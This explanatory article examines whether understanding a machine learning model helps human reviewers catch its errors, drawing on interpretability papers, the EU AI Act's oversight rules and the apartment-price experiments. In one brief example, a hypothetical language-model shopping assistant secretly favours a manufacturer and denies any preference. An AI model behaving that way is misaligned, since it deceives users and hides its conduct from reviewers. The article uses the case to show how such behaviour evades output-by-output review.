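# Human oversight of machine learning models: does understanding a model help people catch its errors?

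## What oversight asks of a reviewer, and what it means to understand a model

Human oversight of a machine learning model means that a person watches what the model produces and can step in when it goes wrong. The model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output, such as a brain scan into a probability of bleeding or a loan application into a credit score. In the simplest arrangement, one person, the reviewer, looks at each output and accepts, corrects or rejects it.

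Human oversight protects people only if the reviewer notices the wrong outputs. A common view in computer science, and now in law, is that someone who understands a model is better placed to catch its errors. This view is one of the main justifications for interpretability, the field of methods and model designs that aim to let people understand how a model reaches its outputs. It is a claim about how people behave, and experimenters have tested it directly. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what "understanding" and "error" mean, since each word has several meanings.

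### Where the claim comes from

By the mid-2010s, many papers offered interpretable models without saying what the interpretability was for. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the motives and found them diverse and sometimes conflicting. They shared a concern that training pushes a model towards accurate predictions on test data, while the people who deploy it also care about other things. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be ethical and lawful as well as accurate, but developers typically cannot optimise for ethics or legality directly. People ask to see inside the model because its test score doesn't measure these qualities.

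Lipton also argued that the case for keeping a human in charge depends on where a model errs as well as how often. If a model fails on the same cases that people get wrong, handing over control isn't expected to make results worse, but if it fails on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage in human supervision. In this argument, the supervisor needs task knowledge, meaning knowledge of the right answer that does not depend on the model, but does not need to understand the model.

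A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made the link between understanding and checking explicit in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argued that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can verify whether that reasoning is sound by criteria such as safety and non-discrimination, which developers often cannot express completely in numbers. They called the underlying problem incompleteness. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so they cannot test them all, and an explanation may reveal the gap. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty that statisticians can quantify, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not think every system needed explaining. Software that sorts letters by postal code runs without explanation because its mistakes have slight consequences or because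 long use has given people grounds to trust it.

As Doshi-Velez and Kim state it, the claim is about checking a model's reasoning against general criteria. The argument does not automatically apply to spotting that a particular answer is wrong. They did want researchers to test this, and they listed several ways to judge an explanation, including whether it leads real users to identify more errors on real tasks.

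Others agreed that people need to understand models but disagreed about how to make that possible. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to the practice of building a model nobody can read and then adding explanations to it, and proposed building models that people can interpret from the start. This disagreement leaves untested whether understanding a model helps people catch its errors, since a reviewer could in principle be no more alert with a readable model than with an unreadable one.

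### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, gives the claim a legal form. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview argues for rules partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. High-risk uses under the Act include scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating people's credit.

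Article 14 sets the oversight rules for high-risk systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

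- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
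- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, for example with a stop button.

The first item pairs understanding with detecting faults in a single clause, much as the interpretability literature does. *Recital 73*, from the Act's preamble, adds that systems should include mechanisms that help an overseer decide if, when and how to intervene. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

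Article 14 regulates what a system enables its overseers to do, but not whether they do it or how many errors they must catch. It includes a more direct safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

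None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for exam scoring, CV sorting and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. The postponement covers both Article 14 and Article 26. Systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so an employer could keep using an existing CV-sorting tool, unaltered, without these obligations. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

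The same regulation also softened a more general duty on providers and deployers, who once had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They must now take measures to support that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The official reason for the later dates is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), identified the relevant draft for oversight as prEN 18229-1, which was then still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and thinks the changes mostly gave the EU more time. The delay also leaves time to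 find out what sort of understanding an overseer can use.

### What makes oversight effective

Legal texts describe the overseer's position more than the work. Researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy tried to describe the work in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). They had met at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

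That last condition is the hardest to meet. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, uses a shorter definition, in which oversight is the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene (EDPS, 2025). A diligent reviewer who misses every error would meet this definition, but under the Dagstuhl definition that reviewer's oversight would be ineffective.

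Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly ambitious levels of effective oversight. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the person has to recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, and ideally the person and system together do better than either could alone. The claim that understanding a model helps people catch its errors is mainly about error detection, though a reviewer who rejects right outputs along with wrong ones will never reach synergy.

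Their paper also lists preconditions for oversight, using the example of a hospital AI tool that examines head scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. To monitor the tool, a radiologist needs relevant information to be available, and has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the radiologist also needs the ability to act, including the authority and the skill, and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. A radiologist without permission to change the report could recognize a false alarm but not correct it.

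Understanding the model is one of several things that contribute to oversight. It most obviously helps a reviewer interpret the model's output. For example, a radiologist who knows that the tool reacts to a certain scanning artefact can discount a region highlighted because of it. Understanding may not help the reviewer notice a problem in the first place, which depends on attention, the interface and the time available. Gaube and colleagues warn that neither explanations nor transparency guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention, that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. They see an illusion of control when reviewers are responsible but have no real power to prevent harm.

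### Prediction, mechanism and failure

People who say they understand a model may mean that they can predict its decisions, that they know how it computes them, or that they know where it fails. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. A clerk who has watched it for a year may be able to predict that it will refuse nearly anyone with two recent late payments. An engineer may know how it computes each decision, including the weight it gives each item in the application. An auditor with a file of past loans may know where it fails, perhaps with people who have just become self-employed. Neither the clerk nor the auditor needs to know how the model computes its decisions.

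Researchers often test whether people can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, one of the experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, participants see an explanation and an input and predict what the model will output. They are scored on whether they match the model, "regardless of the true output", so a participant who correctly predicts a mistake gets full marks. This is a reasonable way to test whether someone understands a model, but it doesn't by itself measure whether they would object to the model's answer.

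Knowledge of the mechanism comes in degrees. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency, simulatability, applies when a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Such a person can therefore also predict the output. A weaker notion, decomposability, requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. The weakest requires that people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a unique solution, as they can for linear models. Even a simple type of model may not be simulatable. A rule list can be unwieldy in length, and Lipton pointed out that a compact neural network may then be more transparent. A simple model also isn't decomposable if its inputs mean nothing to a reader.

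A model can also mislead people when its parts are easy to read. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a positive weight seems to mean that increasing the input increases the outcome. Lipton gives the example of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who correctly understands what a positive weight does in the calculation could still wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk.

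Reviewers often see an explanation of a model's output rather than the mechanism that produced it. An explanation is information shown with the output that purports to give the model's reason for it. Lipton called such aids post-hoc interpretations, and they include plain-language sentences, highlighted parts of an image and similar past cases. They can be useful without revealing how the model works. For example, a similar past case may remind a doctor of something relevant even if the model never made the comparison.

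Knowledge of where the model fails is the most directly useful for catching errors, and it is closest to the "capacities and limitations" in Article 14. For the claim under test to hold, the other forms of understanding must somehow lead to this knowledge. One way is for the reviewer to combine them with knowledge of the task. Suppose a loan officer sees that the bank's model has no input for savings, and knows that an applicant has a lot of savings. The officer then has a reason to doubt a refusal, but only if they also know that savings matter.

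### Wrong outputs, systematic faults and hidden behaviour

The errors a reviewer looks for also vary in scale. The smallest is a single wrong output, such as a missed bleed on one patient's scan. The reviewer has that case at hand and often little time. Real-time oversight, as Gaube and colleagues call it, is aimed at such errors. Someone halts, changes or overrides the output before it does damage.

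A systematic fault makes a model err in the same way on a whole class of inputs. Lipton describes a model from 2015 that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. These patients died less often in the data because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. Comparing individual predictions with the hospital's records would not have exposed the fault, because the predictions matched the records. To find it, a reviewer had to see the general pattern and know enough medicine to be suspicious of it.

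Systemic oversight deals with faults of this size. Developers or auditors examine how a system behaves over many cases and then retrain or redesign it. Doshi-Velez and Kim made a related distinction between local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision, and global interpretability, knowing what patterns a model has in general. They thought global interpretability might matter for detecting bias and local interpretability for justifying a particular decision. Evidence that one kind helps with its own task is therefore weak evidence that it helps with the other task.

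Hidden behaviour is a tendency that a model has but does not disclose when asked. For example, a shopping assistant built on a language model might favour one manufacturer whenever two products are about equally good, but deny having any preference. Each recommendation is defensible, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time may have nothing to correct. To find the preference, an investigator would have to compare many outputs or examine the model's internal workings.

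### How to tell whether a reviewer catches errors

A reviewer's performance on single outputs can be scored by treating monitoring as a signal detection task, as Gaube and colleagues do. Signal detection is a framework from psychology for deciding whether something is present when the evidence is imperfect. Here, the thing to detect is an error. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer recognises as wrong or corrects. A false alarm occurs when the reviewer rejects an output that was right. Both measures matter because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but doesn't help separate right outputs from wrong ones.

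Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, which Article 14 describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, and which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains as overtrust. Another cause is a lack of knowledge about the task. A reviewer may examine a wrong answer with care and suspicion and still accept it because they don't know enough to see what is wrong. A warning about overtrust might reduce automation bias, but it would not give the reviewer the missing knowledge.

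Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reviewer catches errors, as an invented example shows. A model produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. A reviewer judges all of them, first unaided and then with help, such as an explanation beside each output.

| | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Right outputs rejected (false alarms) | 20 | 12 |
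| Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 16 |
| Overall accuracy of the reviewer's judgements | 70% | 72% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 25% | 15% |

Accuracy goes up by two points, and a study that reported only that figure would count the help as a modest success. Meanwhile the catch rate has fallen from 50% to 20%. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, then

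accuracy = *p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false-alarm rate).

When *p* is 0.2, lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point improves accuracy four times as much as raising the catch rate by one point. This ratio grows as errors become rarer. A reviewer who accepted all 100 outputs without looking would have 80% accuracy, higher than either column in the table, but would catch no errors.

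In the example, the help made the reviewer less able to tell wrong outputs from right ones, as well as more willing to accept outputs. Signal detection theory treats these as separate changes and measures the ability as *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A value of zero means the reviewer does no better than guessing. With help, *d′* drops from about 0.67 to about 0.19. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong also rises, from 10 in 70 (14%) without help to 16 in 84 (19%) with it. That is barely better than having no reviewer, since 20% of the outputs are wrong before review.

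Whether the help is still worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The help leads to six more missed errors and eight fewer false alarms, so it does net harm if a missed error is more than one and a third times as bad as a false alarm. That trade might be fine for a tool that suggests film titles, but not for one that looks for bleeding in the brain, where a false alarm may mean a second look and a miss may mean a death.

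## The apartment-price experiments: seeing inside a model and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most direct tests of whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its errors. It reports four experiments using apartment prices, with 3,800 participants, and the results were first posted in 2018. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, so they couldn't choose whichever analysis came out best.

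The participants were people in the United States who took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan with help from a model. The researchers expected people who could see the model's formula to be better at correcting its mistakes. In three of the experiments they did worse than those who couldn't see it, and in the remaining one the researchers detected no difference.

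### The same prices, shown in different ways

The simpler of the two models in the study was a linear regression with two features, as researchers call a model's inputs. It calculated a price from the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other model had six more features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers gave it the same weights for bathrooms and floor area and the same $260,000 deduction, then fitted the six remaining weights to sales from 2013 to 2015. Each model accounted for 82% of the variation in selling prices.

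Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its formula either visible or hidden. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model. The researchers rounded the models' prices to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used apartments for which the two rounded prices agreed. For those apartments, everyone with a model saw the same price, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

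Participants also saw all eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had, so people with the two-feature model knew things that the model did not use, such as the number of bedrooms. Decision-making researchers call this the broken leg problem. A model may be very good at predicting whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has a broken leg should ignore its prediction.

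In a training phase, participants saw the model's price for each of ten apartments, estimated the price themselves, and then learned what the apartment had sold for. They then worked through twelve new apartments without feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. Ten of these apartments had ordinary layouts and two had too many bathrooms. The two unusual apartments always came last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

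The researchers took three main measurements:

- simulation error, the gap between the model's price and the participant's guess at that price;
- deviation, the gap between the model's price and the participant's own estimate of the selling price;
- prediction error, the gap between the participant's own estimate and the real selling price.

On ordinary apartments, a small deviation from the model's prediction was generally good, because the model was more accurate on average than the participants. When the model badly overpriced an apartment, the researchers counted a large deviation as detecting and correcting the mistake, whether or not the participant understood why the model was wrong. Participants did not accept or reject outputs, so the experiments measure correction in dollars and do not give a catch rate.

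### How two bathrooms add $700,000

Apartment 12, the last in the test, was a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come out at $816,000. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, as they would for an apartment of any size. The eight-feature formula has the same bathroom weight, so they add $700,000 there too if the other features stay fixed. That model's price for apartment 12 was $1,475,960, which also rounds to $1.5 million.

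Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attributed the mistake to the models not accounting for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. A linear model of this kind adds the same amount to the predicted price for every bathroom, even when a third bathroom takes up space in a small one-bedroom apartment.

Apartment 11 was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet, and it sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1,190,000 (83% too high), and the eight-feature model predicted $1,099,550 (69% too high). It was the only apartment for which the models' rounded predictions differed.

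Apartment 12 never existed, so it has no selling price, and the claim that the model overpriced it rests on the researchers' judgement. Real sales in the study support that judgement. Apartment 11 was slightly larger and sold for less than half of $1.5 million, and a 788-square-foot, one-bathroom apartment in the fourth experiment sold for $1.17 million. But these two prices are far apart, so nobody can say exactly how much a participant should have taken off the model's price.

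The researchers had reasons to expect an effect in either direction. Someone who understands the formula may be better able to see that it has overpriced an apartment, but may also follow it more closely because it makes sense to them. The researchers therefore preregistered only that the groups would differ, although their intuition was that seeing the formula would help people catch its mistakes.

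### Predicting the model and following it

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Its average results for the ten ordinary apartments were:

| | Two features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, visible | Eight features, hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | $132,000 | $206,000 | $261,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Deviation from the model | $155,000 | $144,000 | $164,000 | $151,000 | – |
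| Prediction error | $233,000 | $232,000 | $248,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

People who could see the two-feature formula were by far the best at predicting the model's price (*t*(994) = −12.06, *p* < 0.001). The *t* statistic is the size of a difference relative to its statistical uncertainty, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were really no difference. People who could see the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with people who had the same model with its formula hidden.

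The researchers also expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference (*t*(994) = 0.67, *p* = 0.5). People who saw the two-feature formula did report more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. All four groups with a model were more accurate than the group without one, but all would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price.

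New York's high prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the second experiment divided the prices by ten to bring them close to the national median. Among 750 new participants, those who could see the two-feature model's formula again predicted the model's output best (*t*(594) = −10.41, *p* < 0.001) but followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model (*t*(594) = 0.49, *p* = 0.626). The difference in confidence did not reappear.

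The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, used a different measure of how closely people followed the model, called weight of advice. It is how far a person's revised estimate moves toward the model's price, divided by the gap between that price and their first estimate. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a model's price of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average was 0.64 with the visible two-feature formula and 0.60 with the hidden eight-feature one, which is not a significant difference (*t*(819) = 1.27, *p* = 0.205). Another group saw the hidden model's prices under the label "Human Expert" and gave them about the same weight.

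These planned comparisons set the simplest visible model against the most complex hidden one. In their appendix, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compare visible and hidden formulas more broadly. In the first experiment, people who could see a formula deviated slightly more from the model on ordinary apartments (*p* = 0.016). In the third, they gave its advice more weight (*p* = 0.001). Visibility may therefore affect how closely people follow a model, but the direction wasn't consistent across the experiments.

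### Correcting the model

In both of the first two experiments, people who could see the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price for apartment 12 than people who could not. In the first, the four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People without a model gave lower estimates, probably because seeing the model's price had raised everyone else's.

For apartment 11, the researchers found no significant difference in deviation between people who could see the formula and people who couldn't. After the second experiment, they suggested that the apartment's layout may not have been unusual enough. But people who could see the formula estimated the real price of $649,000 less accurately in both experiments (*F*(1, 994) = 31.98, *p* < 0.001 in the first; *F*(1, 594) = 7.16, *p* = 0.008 in the second). The *F* statistic plays a similar role to *t*, and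 can compare more than two groups at once.

Both results can be true because deviation, as the researchers first defined it, ignores direction. Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million for an apartment whose actual price is $649,000. Estimates of $1 million and $1.4 million deviate equally from the prediction, but the first is $351,000 too high and the second is $751,000 too high. Two groups can therefore deviate equally from the model's predictions while one is much further from the actual prices.

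In the third experiment, participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, then went through the apartments again with its prices shown. This time, people who could see the model's formula corrected its prices for both unusual apartments about as well as those who couldn't.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, investigated why. It used only the two-feature model, again with the formula visible or hidden, and participants no longer guessed the model's price before seeing it. Half of them got a warning whenever an apartment had an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and were asked to take this into account. The two such apartments were apartment 12 again and a 350-square-foot apartment that also had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced the second at $1,140,000, compared with $440,000 for an apartment of that size with one bathroom. This time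 the researchers measured the direction of each deviation as well as its size, so that only lower estimates counted as correction.

Without the warning, people who could see the formula valued apartment 12 at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who could not. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. For the smaller apartment, people who could see the formula averaged $1.03 million without the warning and $0.89 million with it, while those who could not averaged $0.92 million and $0.84 million. Overall, the warning helped people correct the model's mistakes on both apartments (*t*(791) = −4.72 and *t*(795) = −5.00, both *p* < 0.001).

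The tests of deviation across the four experiments were:

| Experiment | Apartment | People who saw the formula, compared with those who did not | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | No significant difference | *F*(3, 994) = 1.03, *p* = 0.379 |
| 1 | 12 | Corrected less | *F*(1, 994) = 8.81, *p* = 0.003 |
| 2 | 11 | No significant difference | *t*(594) = −1.82, *p* = 0.069 |
| 2 | 12 | Corrected less | *t*(594) = −4.16, *p* < 0.001 |
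| 3 | 11 | No significant difference | *t*(798) = −0.96, *p* = 0.337 |
| 3 | 12 | No significant difference | *t*(798) = −0.19, *p* = 0.847 |
| 4, no warning | 12 | Corrected less | *t*(393) = −3.65, *p* < 0.001 |
| 4, no warning | 350 sq ft | Corrected less | *t*(395) = −3.51, *p* < 0.001 |
| 4, warning | 12 | No significant difference | *t*(401) = −0.004, *p* = 0.996 |
| 4, warning | 350 sq ft | No significant difference | *t*(394) = −1.64, *p* = 0.101 |

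The warning in this experiment appeared beside both apartments designed to fool the model and beside no others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual inputs, but such a detector would sometimes miss them and sometimes raise false alarms. It also would not flag large errors on ordinary inputs. In the first three experiments, the two-feature model undervalued an ordinary three-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 1,530 square feet by $560,000, a slightly larger error in dollars than the one on apartment 11.

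### Information overload and anchoring

The researchers proposed that two things combined to produce the effect. One is visual information overload, in which the numbers in a formula draw a person's attention away from the rest of the screen, making them less likely to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms.

The other is anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their own guess at the model's price still on the screen. People who saw the two-feature formula could predict the model well, so their guesses for apartment 12 were high. People with a hidden formula apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they tended to guess lower and had a better anchor for their final estimate.

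In the third experiment, participants looked at every apartment before any formula could distract them, and the number on the screen was now their own first estimate of the selling price. Because both things changed at once, the null result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The fourth experiment is more informative because participants didn't guess the model's price, so they had no guess to anchor on. Without the warning, people who could see the formula still corrected less. Anchoring on a guess may have added to the effect in the earlier experiments, but it isn't necessary for it. The model's own price was still on the screen as a possible anchor, but it was the same for everyone. When people were warned where to look, the difference between the groups shrank or vanished, as one would expect if the formula had been drawing attention away from the apartment.

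Even so, "overload" may be the wrong word, because the formula in the fourth experiment contained only three numbers. An eight-feature formula should also be far more distracting than a two-feature one, but in the earlier experiments the number of features did not seem to have a strong effect on correction. A visible calculation may instead make a price look justified, and the warning may have given people a reason to doubt it. The researchers did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so their data cannot rule this out.

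In a small pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price, saw the model and its price, and revised their estimate before moving on to the next apartment. People who could see the two-feature formula soon began to make first estimates close to the model's price before they had seen it (*t*(239) = −3.42, *p* < 0.001). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that these participants had learned the formula's weights and were applying them to new apartments. This would help on ordinary apartments, since the model was more accurate than the participants. But a reviewer who has learned from the model that a bathroom is worth $350,000 no longer has an independent opinion to check that figure against.

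### What does not follow

Showing people a formula does not ensure that they understand it, so the experiments do not show that understanding a model makes people worse at catching its errors. The eight-feature formula is the clearest example. To use it, participants had to multiply and add eight terms. The weight on total rooms was confusing because it was negative, so more rooms meant a lower price. This compensated for the overlap between total rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw this formula were worse than everyone else at predicting the model's output, so their failure to correct it is weak evidence about the effect of understanding.

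The two-feature formula provides a better test. People who saw it did better than any other group at simulating the model, the usual measure of understanding, but they were no better at correcting its mistakes. This is evidence against the idea that being able to predict a model is enough to make a reviewer notice its mistakes. The evidence is limited, because participants could work out the price without asking whether $350,000 was a sensible value for a third bathroom.

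Participants also had little reason to question the model, because they received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50 however accurate they were. They were not property professionals, and an experienced valuer might immediately notice three bathrooms in 726 square feet, whether or not the model's formula was shown. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that experts, other tasks and other kinds of model might give different results. They also tested only one type of large mistake, in which extra bathrooms inflated the predicted price.

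Seeing inside the model helped the researchers themselves. They noticed that its large weight on bathrooms would produce absurd prices, and invented the apartments on which it would fail accordingly. They had time to study the formula and were looking for its weak points, whereas participants had a series of prices to estimate.

Their suggestions follow from the idea that attention is the problem. They recommend flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. They tested flagging directly. The third experiment supports asking for an estimate first, although it changed several things at once. No experiment tested showing the formula only on request.

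### Other models, other people

The second and fourth experiments reproduced the main result with new participants, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. But the same team ran all four experiments and used the same kind of task in each. Later studies changed the task, the model or the participants, and none of those discussed here repeated the bathroom test with professional valuers.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, presented their work as a test of whether the apartment findings generalise. They recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk and used models that predicted Airbnb listing prices. Participants chose between models rather than looking for mistakes. In each trial they saw bar charts showing which features mattered to two models, and picked the one they thought would be more accurate in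 practice. One model was trained on New York data and the other on Los Angeles data. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

Some participants saw the weights of a simple linear model, others saw the output of SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and a control group saw random bars. People chose correctly 51% and 54% of the time with the two types of linear model, 62% with SHAP and 55% with random bars. The number of features shown made no detectable difference. Dinu and colleagues suspected that people who saw random bars had picked the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, which would have given the right answer slightly more than half the time. The study adds to doubts that seeing a model's weights helps people judge it, but it doesn't test whether they notice a particular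 wrong price.

In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) compared decisions people made with a black-box model and with interpretable ones. They accounted for each person's prior beliefs and calculated how much reliance on the model would have been rational given the available information. They found that interpretable models can lead to overreliance, and that the amount varies between models that most researchers would consider equally interpretable.

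In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, the same three researchers, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, also examined the effect of format. They showed people one model either as a set of logical rules or as a score that adds up points. The two versions were logically equivalent, but people relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole numbers with decimals to make it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules. People may therefore trust a simple-looking formula more than an awkward one, which is hard to explain by overload alone.

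Expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, ran a preregistered experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. Kaur and colleagues explain this by bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and mental capacity settle for an answer that seems good enough. Their experiment measured how well practitioners understood the model and data, which is an earlier step than correcting the model's errors.

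DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found a different kind of failure in a field experiment at a large fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. They gave employees who allocate products either an interpretable algorithm or an uninterpretable one. According to an account from MIT Sloan, which published the study as a working paper, the employees trusted the uninterpretable one more. When the interpretable algorithm recommended something surprising, they tried to work out its reasoning, believed they understood it, and often overruled it. They rejected recommendations they should have accepted, while the apartment participants had followed a bad price too closely. In both studies, seeing how the model worked did not make people better at telling when it was wrong.

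## Why predicting a model's answer differs from knowing that it is wrong

In the apartment experiments, people who could see the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices, but they were no better at correcting absurd ones. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical argument for why someone can predict a model's answer without being able to tell that it is wrong. The argument implies that once a reviewer has seen a model's output, an explanation of that output can't help them judge whether it is right unless they also know something about the task.

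### The right answer, the output and the error

The argument concerns classification, in which a model sorts inputs into categories. Take a model that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review *X*, Chen and colleagues define three functions:

- *f*(*X*) is the right answer, in this case whether the review really is fake;
- *g*(*X*) is the model's output;
- *z*(*X*) is 1 if *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*) and 0 if they are equal, so it marks the model's errors.

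The reviewer has their own approximation of each function. Their beliefs about which reviews are fake are written *f*ᴴ, their beliefs about which label the model will give are *g*ᴴ, and their beliefs about when that label is wrong are *z*ᴴ. In this account, understanding a function means having an approximation that matches it. A simulation test compares *g*ᴴ with *g*, while the catch rate and false-alarm rate compare *z*ᴴ with *z*. Chen and colleagues examined 32 papers that had measured people's understanding of models and found that every measure concerned one of these three functions.

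The last ingredient is *H*, the reviewer's task knowledge. It includes beliefs such as "older people are less likely to reoffend", which may be wrong, but not general abilities such as telling apart the colours on a chart.

With only two possible answers, anyone who knows the model's answer, *g*(*X*), and whether it is right, *z*(*X*), also knows the true answer, *f*(*X*). If the model labels a review genuine and the label is wrong, the review is fake. When there are many possible answers, knowing that the model is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) imagines an image-labelling task with 1,000 categories and a model that is right only 10% of the time. Avery and Blake can both tell perfectly whether the model is right, and when it is wrong they label the image themselves. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the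 model, Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Avery does better because Avery knows more about *f*, even though both know *z* equally well.

### Emulation and discovery

How much a reviewer needs from an explanation depends on whether people already know the right answers. In what Chen and colleagues call an emulation task, people know the right answer for every input (*f*ᴴ = *f*). Examples include recognising objects in photographs and sorting articles by topic, where human judgements usually serve as the right answers and developers build the model to imitate them. In a discovery task, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people do not know all the right answers. Many real tasks fall in between.

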